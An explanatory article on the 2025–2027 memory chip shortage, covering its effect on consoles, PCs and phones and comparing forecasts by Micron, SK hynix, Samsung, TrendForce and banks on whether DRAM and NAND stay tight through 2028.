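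Valve, the American company that runs the PC game store Steam, announced new hardware in November 2025, just as memory prices began to rise sharply. Its Steam Machine is a small living-room PC with 16 GB of main memory and another 8 GB for graphics. Valve planned to release it in early 2026 and had not yet set a price. In February it said that the shortage of memory and storage had forced it to reconsider both the price and the schedule. It also warned that its handheld, the Steam Deck, would be out of stock at times for the same reason. Valve is too small to commit to buying memory on the scale of Sony or Apple, and because the Steam Machine was new, it had no memory stockpiled for it from before the shortage.

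### The next PlayStation and Xbox

Microsoft has announced its next console but not its price or release date. In March 2026 it said the console, code-named Project Helix, would run both Xbox and PC games. It plans to send early versions to game developers starting in 2027. In February 2026, Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, which designs the main chip, told investors that work on the chip was on track to support a launch in 2027. The chip could be ready by then, but developers normally need a year or more with early hardware, so a 2027 launch would be quick even if memory were cheap.

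Mark Cerny, who leads the design of Sony's consoles, said in October 2025 that technologies he was developing with AMD would appear in a console in a few years. In May 2026 Sony's chief executive, Hiroki Totoki, said the company had not decided when to launch its next console or what to charge for it.

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in February 2026 that Sony was considering delaying the next PlayStation to 2028 or even 2029 because of the memory shortage. Leaked specifications from 2025 give the next PlayStation 30 GB of memory and the next Xbox as much as 48 GB. Neither Sony nor Microsoft has confirmed these amounts, and both could still change them.

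If the leaks are accurate, the designs date from when memory was cheap. At the average DRAM price in the summer of 2025, 30 GB would have cost about $115 and 48 GB about $180. A year later the same amounts cost roughly $455 and $730. At that price, the DRAM alone in an Xbox with 48 GB would cost Microsoft more than $700. Microsoft could use less memory or charge as much for the console as for a good gaming PC, which might suit a console that also runs PC games.

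A launch also takes a lot of memory at once. If Sony wanted to sell 15 million consoles in the first year or so with 30 GB each, it would need 450 million GB, almost 1% of the DRAM the world now makes in a year. It would have to reserve that amount well ahead. Micron's customers were already negotiating for 2028 by September 2026, so a console maker planning a 2028 launch has to decide soon, without knowing what memory will cost at launch.

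If Sony waited until 2029 to release its next console and DRAM prices halved by then, it would save over $200 on each console with 30 GB. But it would have to sell the PlayStation 5 for nine years, and developers would have to keep making games for hardware from 2020. This is less of a problem than it used to be, because Sony earns so much from games and services on the consoles people already own.

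### Buying a device in 2027 or 2028

Micron's forecast covers memory supply and demand rather than device prices, but it makes a return to 2025 prices very unlikely in 2027. Device makers would need much cheaper memory, and Micron expects customers to compete even harder for it. People buying next year will probably pay more than today for the same specification, or get less memory for the same money, especially on cheaper devices.

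IDC advises buying now, Gangwar reports. That makes sense for someone who needs a new device soon, because a $700 laptop will cost about $810 in a year if prices rise 15.7%. The case is weaker for someone whose old laptop still works well. A $700 laptop that lasts five years costs $140 a year, so keeping the old one for another year saves more than the $110 that waiting would add to the price. Waiting makes less sense if the old laptop is too slow for its owner's work or no longer gets security updates.

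Deciding how much memory to buy is harder than usual. A laptop with soldered memory needs enough for its whole life, and paying for 16 GB today may be cheaper than replacing an 8 GB machine two years early. A desktop owner can start with less and add more if prices fall before the desktop is due for replacement.

Micron's forecast gives buyers little guidance on 2028 because it leaves open whether that year will be better or worse than 2027. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028 but thinks much of the new capacity will go to AI and server customers first. Even then, shoppers would have to wait, because PC makers took about a quarter to pass on higher costs and will be slower to pass on lower ones. HP, with a margin of 3.0%, would probably use the first savings to rebuild its profit. IDC said in June that PC prices were unlikely to return to 2025 levels even as memory capacity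 grows over the following two years.

Some kinds of memory could also get cheaper while the market as a whole stays tight. TrendForce said on December 3 that prices of phone storage and LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, could start falling earlier than expected in 2027, according to GeekRadar, partly because phone makers have cut production so much that they need less. Counterpoint still expects phone memory prices in general to rise in early 2027, which may be true of the newer types used in better phones. A fall in LPDDR4X prices would help the cheapest phones most, but it would not bring them back immediately. A maker that has dropped its $150 model would first have to order parts, restart production and persuade shops to stock it.

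## How reliable the forecast is

TrendForce expects phone storage to start getting cheaper in 2027, but Mehrotra expects both storage and memory to be much tighter that year. Micron benefits when customers fear running short and when investors believe high prices will last, so its forecast is more credible if companies without those interests agree with it.

### Samsung and SK hynix

SK hynix went further than Micron when it reported its results on October 28, saying it expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its managers told analysts that DRAM and HBM output was "effectively sold out" through 2029 and that customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). "Effectively sold out" includes purchases that customers were still negotiating. Signed long-term agreements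 with 14 customers cover a little over half of capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

A day later, Samsung said it expected AI demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). It had sold all its HBM for 2027, signed long-term agreements with 10 large customers and begun talks with 10 more, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*. For 2028, Samsung predicted only that supply would stay tight and attributed that view to market research firms. A month later, one of those firms, TrendForce, forecast that DRAM prices would fall in 2028.

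The three makers' agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. They all profit from scarcity. In the third quarter, the operating margin was 80% at SK hynix and 72% at Samsung's chip division. They also sell to the same cloud companies and may be counting the same orders.

The contracts are better evidence, because customers put up money for them. SK hynix's agreements typically last five years and include deposits and a negotiated price range, 董 reports. A cloud company that expected plentiful memory in 2028 would do better to wait. But the contracts are also partly insurance. A company might sign even if it thought a severe shortage unlikely, because a data center without memory earns nothing.

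SK hynix expects the DRAM demand that makers can meet to grow by a mid-20s percentage in 2027, close to Micron's forecast for supply growth. But the demand makers can meet can't grow faster than supply for long, so this figure is weak evidence about whether the gap between total demand and supply will widen.

### What buyers said

Few buyers predict low prices soon, even though they would prefer them. HP still expects higher memory costs in its 2027 fiscal year. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February 2026 that there would be no relief until 2028, but he was repeating what memory makers had said, so his forecast is not really independent of theirs.

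Gerry Chen, general manager of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, also expects the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as memory makers sign more long-term agreements (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*). Team Group buys chips, but it also holds a stock of them that gains value when prices rise. In late October, industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). The makers' total output is growing, so this forecast is probably about the supply left for module makers and other buyers without contracts.

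The largest American cloud companies raised their spending plans in October, but Chinese cloud companies began cutting their 2027 memory orders during the fourth quarter. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* that their reasons included a shortage of AI accelerators and existing inventory. For DRAM, they cut only orders outside their long-term agreements.

### Research firms and banks

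TrendForce sells its research to both memory makers and their customers, so it has less reason than Micron to favor either side. On September 30, the day of Micron's call, it forecast that fourth-quarter contract prices would rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for NAND, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce extended the DRAM forecast through 2027 in November. The last column of the table is based on the midpoint of each range.

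| Quarter | Forecast rise in conventional DRAM contract price | Price, if Jul–Sep 2026 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2026 | 10–15% | 113 |
| Jan–Mar 2027 | 5–10% | 121 |
| Apr–Jun 2027 | 3–8% | 128 |
| Jul–Sep 2027 | 0–5% | 131 |
| Oct–Dec 2027 | 0–5% | 134 |

On November 27 TrendForce added a forecast for 2028. In its central scenario, conventional DRAM contract prices fall in the first quarter of that year, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). In a weaker scenario, server makers buy much less, companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks, and prices start falling a quarter earlier.

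A fall in prices in early 2028 would not by itself prove Micron wrong. If prices follow the table, they will end 2027 about 50% above their 2026 average and would have to fall by a third to return to it. Prices could therefore fall every quarter in 2028 and still be higher than in 2026. But falling contract prices would mean buyers were gaining bargaining power, which is hard to reconcile with a market "much tighter" than one in which prices rose every quarter.

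Bank analysts are also more worried about 2028 than about 2027. Goldman Sachs thought 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years, but in November it sharply cut its target prices for Samsung and SK hynix shares under the heading "strong 2027, cautious 2028", according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Jeff Pu of the Chinese broker GF Securities expects DRAM to peak at $16 a gigabyte in 2027 and halve to $8 in 2028, with a 75% fall in the most extreme case, as TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* reports. Even $8 would be about twice the summer 2025 price, based on Counterpoint's average for the third quarter of 2026 and a fourfold rise from a year earlier.

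| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | Much tighter than 2026 | Much tighter than 2026 |
| SK hynix | Shortage | Shortage, lasting through 2030 |
| Samsung | Larger gap than in 2026 | Supply still tight |
| TrendForce | DRAM prices rise, then level off; NAND prices fall | DRAM prices fall |
| Counterpoint | DRAM prices stabilize around midyear | |
| IDC | PC and phone makers short of memory | Some relief in the second half |
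| Goldman Sachs | Perhaps the tightest DRAM supply in 15 years | Caution |
| GF Securities | DRAM price peaks | DRAM price halves |

Most of these forecasts support Micron on DRAM in 2027. In August Gartner also forecast that memory revenue would rise another 28% in 2027, to $1.08 trillion, but revenue is a poor measure of how tight supply is. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow 69% in 2027. Because prices rose during 2026, revenue would still grow by about 53% if prices stayed at their level for the last quarter of 2026 and makers shipped 22% more bits.

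NAND is the weakest part of Micron's forecast. TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and to fall for all product types from the second quarter, Kwon reports. TrendForce expects supply to grow 25–30% in 2027, while SK hynix, which has an incentive to be optimistic, expects NAND demand to grow only by a high-teens percentage.

At those growth rates, whether NAND is still short in 2027 depends on how short it was in 2026. Suppose makers ship 100 units in 2026, and in 2027 supply grows 27% and demand 18%. If customers had wanted 100 units in 2026, makers would have a surplus of 9 units in 2027. If they had wanted 110, the market would still be about 3 units short.

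### A shortage of 2% or of a third

TrendForce also disagrees with Micron about the size of the DRAM shortage. In July, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) put the industry's shortfall at 1–2% in 2026 and forecast a larger one in 2027. Micron had said it could fill only half to two-thirds of its customers' orders.

Both figures could be accurate if they measure different things. Research firms normally base their demand estimates on the machines companies will build, which leaves out buyers high prices have already driven away. Micron counts what customers ask for, including memory for machines they can't currently build.

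Customers may also order more than they need, a practice called double ordering. They may place the same order with several suppliers or order too much from one. A buyer that needs 100 modules and expects its supplier to deliver two-thirds of any order will ask for 150. When other buyers do the same, the supplier fills a smaller share of each order, and buyers ask for even more next time.

The table shows how quickly this can exaggerate a shortage. In every round, buyers need 110 units and makers supply 100. Buyers assume makers will fill the same share of orders as in the round before, so they order enough to get 110.

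| Round | Units ordered | Share of orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 91% |
| 2 | 121 | 83% |
| 3 | 133 | 75% |
| 4 | 146 | 68% |
| 5 | 161 | 62% |

By the fourth round, makers fill about two-thirds of orders, the upper end of Micron's range, though buyers need only 10% more than makers produce. If supply then rises to 110 units, buyers no longer have to exaggerate, and orders fall by a quarter without anyone using less memory. Buyers that had built up stocks would order even less for a while.

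Duplicate orders placed during a shortage can make demand look higher than it is. Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, had committed to buying parts to fill such orders from its customers. When the orders disappeared in 2001, it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory.

Deposits and take-or-pay terms make it expensive for customers to exaggerate their needs in long-term agreements, so inflated orders are probably concentrated outside them. SK hynix told analysts that the purchases it was still negotiating were based on customers' specific plans and were very likely to go ahead. It knows more about those plans than outsiders do, but can't see what the same customers have told Samsung.

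The Chinese cloud companies' cuts were a small test of how much real demand was behind the orders. North American companies quickly bought the server DRAM that became available. They also ordered more solid-state drives, but not enough to replace the canceled Chinese orders. Other buyers were evidently waiting for DRAM, but fewer were waiting for NAND than it had seemed.

### What earlier forecasts were worth

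Memory executives have usually misjudged how long a shortage would last, even when they were right that there was one. In May 2018 Micron announced plans to buy back up to $10 billion of its shares. DRAM contract prices began to fall that October. At the end of that month, Samsung forecast a weak first quarter in 2019, followed by better conditions as demand for memory recovered. Its chip division's operating profit fell from 13.65 trillion won in the third quarter of 2018 to 3.05 trillion won a year later.

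The contract price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.94 the following July. Cloud companies had bought more memory than they needed and spent much of 2019 using it up.

The market turned more gradually after the next peak. In June 2021 Micron expected supply to stay tight into 2022, but DRAM contract prices started to slip in the last quarter of 2021. Micron's revenue held up until spring 2022. On June 30, 2022, the company forecast revenue of $7.2 billion for the next quarter, when analysts expected about $9.1 billion. Its revenue came in at $6.6 billion, and the glut of 2022 and 2023 followed. The analysts, who had no memory to sell, were looking at the same inflated orders and also missed the turn, so self-interest can't fully explain why Micron missed it.

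In the current boom forecasters have mostly erred in the other direction. DRAM prices in early 2026 rose past even the highest scenario that analysts had modeled, according to TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026). TrendForce's forecasts for the whole memory market in 2027 have also risen a great deal:

| TrendForce forecast | Memory revenue in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | $843 billion |
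| May 2026 | more than $1.28 trillion |
| November 2026 | $1.57 trillion |

The first two figures come from TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026), and the third is the sum of the DRAM and NAND forecasts that 권 reports. The November total is much higher than the one from May, but TrendForce had lowered both the DRAM and NAND forecasts from ones it made in between. This cut, after a long run of increases, may be the first sign that the market is turning, or just a correction. TrendForce's prediction of falling prices in 2028 deserves some skepticism because the firm has underestimated this shortage before.

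Some people in the industry think contracts have changed the memory cycle. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, writes that boom and bust is giving way, "for now", to a business limited by supply and governed by contracts. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) expects long-term agreements to moderate price swings, and forecasts about $1.7 trillion in DRAM operating profit for the three big makers between 2026 and 2028. The contracts are firmer than those that failed in 2022, but it's unclear whether makers would enforce them in a glut, and they don't prevent companies from building too many fabs.

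The outlook for supply has changed over the past year. In December 2025, TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025) cited a Korean press report that Samsung and SK hynix were wary of expanding quickly. Their caution was then a reason to expect a long shortage. SK hynix now plans to invest much more in 2027 than in 2026. Its managers argue that more fabs don't necessarily mean more bits, because of HBM and the shrinking gains from new nodes. Their argument holds for 2027 but is weaker for 2029, when several large fabs should be running.

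### AI companies could run short of money

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". The Next Web reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it depends on investors to pay for its expansion.

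In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix that aimed for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, roughly 40% of the world's capacity at the time. The letters don't oblige anyone to buy, and nobody can quickly build enough accelerators to use that much memory. But if plans on that scale influenced how many fabs memory makers are building, a smaller OpenAI would leave them with too much capacity.

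Cloud companies buy most AI memory and earn large profits from other businesses. SK hynix expects their capital spending to grow by more than 60% in 2027. At that rate, spending by the four largest American cloud companies would rise from about $730 billion to nearly $1.2 trillion. Cloud companies can afford to replace a struggling AI company's orders if their other customers want the computing power, as those customers did in 2026.

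TrendForce noted in July that some cloud companies already had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more than their operations brought in. It considers their ability to keep paying one of the main uncertainties for 2027. The weakest buyers are probably the "neoclouds", smaller companies that borrow heavily to rent out AI accelerators. 第一财经 reports that suppliers have begun reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028, partly because Nvidia may change how it helps finance these companies.

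### Data centers could open late

Memory makers can have a bad quarter even if every planned data center eventually opens. A company that can't get power, processors or accelerators for a new building has no immediate use for the memory that would go in it. American cloud companies' DRAM inventories rose in the spring of 2026 because processors arrived late, and a lack of accelerators contributed to the Chinese cuts in the autumn. TrendForce says American policy could also slow construction in the next two years.

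Data centers take a little over half of the world's memory. If they postponed a tenth of their purchases in 2027, about 5% of supply would become available to others. That would turn the shortage into a surplus if the shortfall were still 1–2%, as TrendForce estimates for 2026. But if a third of real demand is unmet, as Micron's figures suggest, other buyers would take the extra memory within weeks and the shortage would continue.

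SK hynix answers that cloud companies have secured more than twice as much electricity for data centers as they had a year earlier, 董 reports. This makes long delays less likely, although a contract for electricity doesn't guarantee that the grid connection will be ready on time. A delay also postpones orders rather than canceling them, so delays in 2027 could make Micron's forecast wrong for that year and more accurate for 2028.

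### Buyers could make do with less

PC and phone makers are already buying less memory because their customers can't afford it. Cloud companies have switched to smaller modules, and Nvidia may be economizing too. Press reports in October described it replacing some 12-layer HBM stacks with 8-layer ones. SK hynix's managers replied that customers short of HBM were spreading a limited supply over more accelerators, and that newer chips would make up much of the lost capacity. An 8-layer stack of 4 GB chips would hold 32 GB, compared with 36 GB for a 12-layer stack of 3 GB chips.

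That answer is persuasive while accelerators are selling out. It would be less persuasive if Nvidia found that customers didn't miss the extra layers, because the saving would then continue after the shortage ended.

A cutback caused by high prices also tends to limit itself. If DRAM prices fell by a third, phone makers would bring back cheap models and PC makers would go back to 16 GB. Their return probably wouldn't keep prices at the 2026 level, which drove many of them away, but it would make a collapse on the scale of 2019 less likely. Cutbacks by AI companies that had run out of customers would be more dangerous, because cheaper memory wouldn't bring those customers back.

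### Prices and shares since the call

The evidence on fourth-quarter contract prices is mixed. In late October Han said DRAM price growth had slowed sharply, in line with TrendForce's forecast of 10–15%. But TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026), an item from the firm's news service, describes a larger increase, led by HBM and server memory. Samsung's figure covers HBM as well as conventional DRAM, so it can be higher than the forecast without contradicting it. Buyers of server memory seem to be facing bigger increases than PC and phone makers, who are closer to the limit of what they can pay.

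Shares in the Korean memory maker SK hynix rose almost 11% on the day of its results. Shares in its Korean rival Samsung fell a day later, despite a record profit, as investors questioned how long the technology boom would last, according to The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026). Share prices reflect expected profits over many years, so they can fall well before the shortage ends.

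### Figures to watch

The table lists the figures that will best test the forecast over the next few months. The dates follow each company's usual schedule.

| Figure | Published | Supports Micron | Counts against Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron's inventory and prices | Late December 2026, then every three months | Inventory stays near 120 days or falls | Inventory rises for two quarters |
| TrendForce's quarterly price forecast | End of December, then every three months | DRAM up more than 10% in early 2027 | DRAM up less than 5% |
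| TrendForce's contract prices | End of each month | NAND keeps rising | NAND falls for all products by spring |
| Cloud companies' 2027 spending plans | Late January and early February 2027 | Growth of 50% or more | Growth below 25%, or delays |
| Samsung's and SK hynix's results | Late January 2027 | Customers ask for more under existing contracts | Customers ask to postpone deliveries |

Cloud companies' spending plans deserve the most attention, because the companies are spending their own money and know how much computing their customers have ordered. Part of any increase will cover higher memory prices, though, so the number of servers and accelerators they expect to install is a better guide than total spending to how much memory they need.

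These figures can't show whether the forecast for 2028 is right. The earliest good evidence will be the contracts customers sign during 2027 for delivery the following year, especially if they accept lower volumes or refuse to pay deposits. TrendForce's contract prices for January 2028, due at the end of that month, will then show whether DRAM prices have begun to fall when the firm expects.
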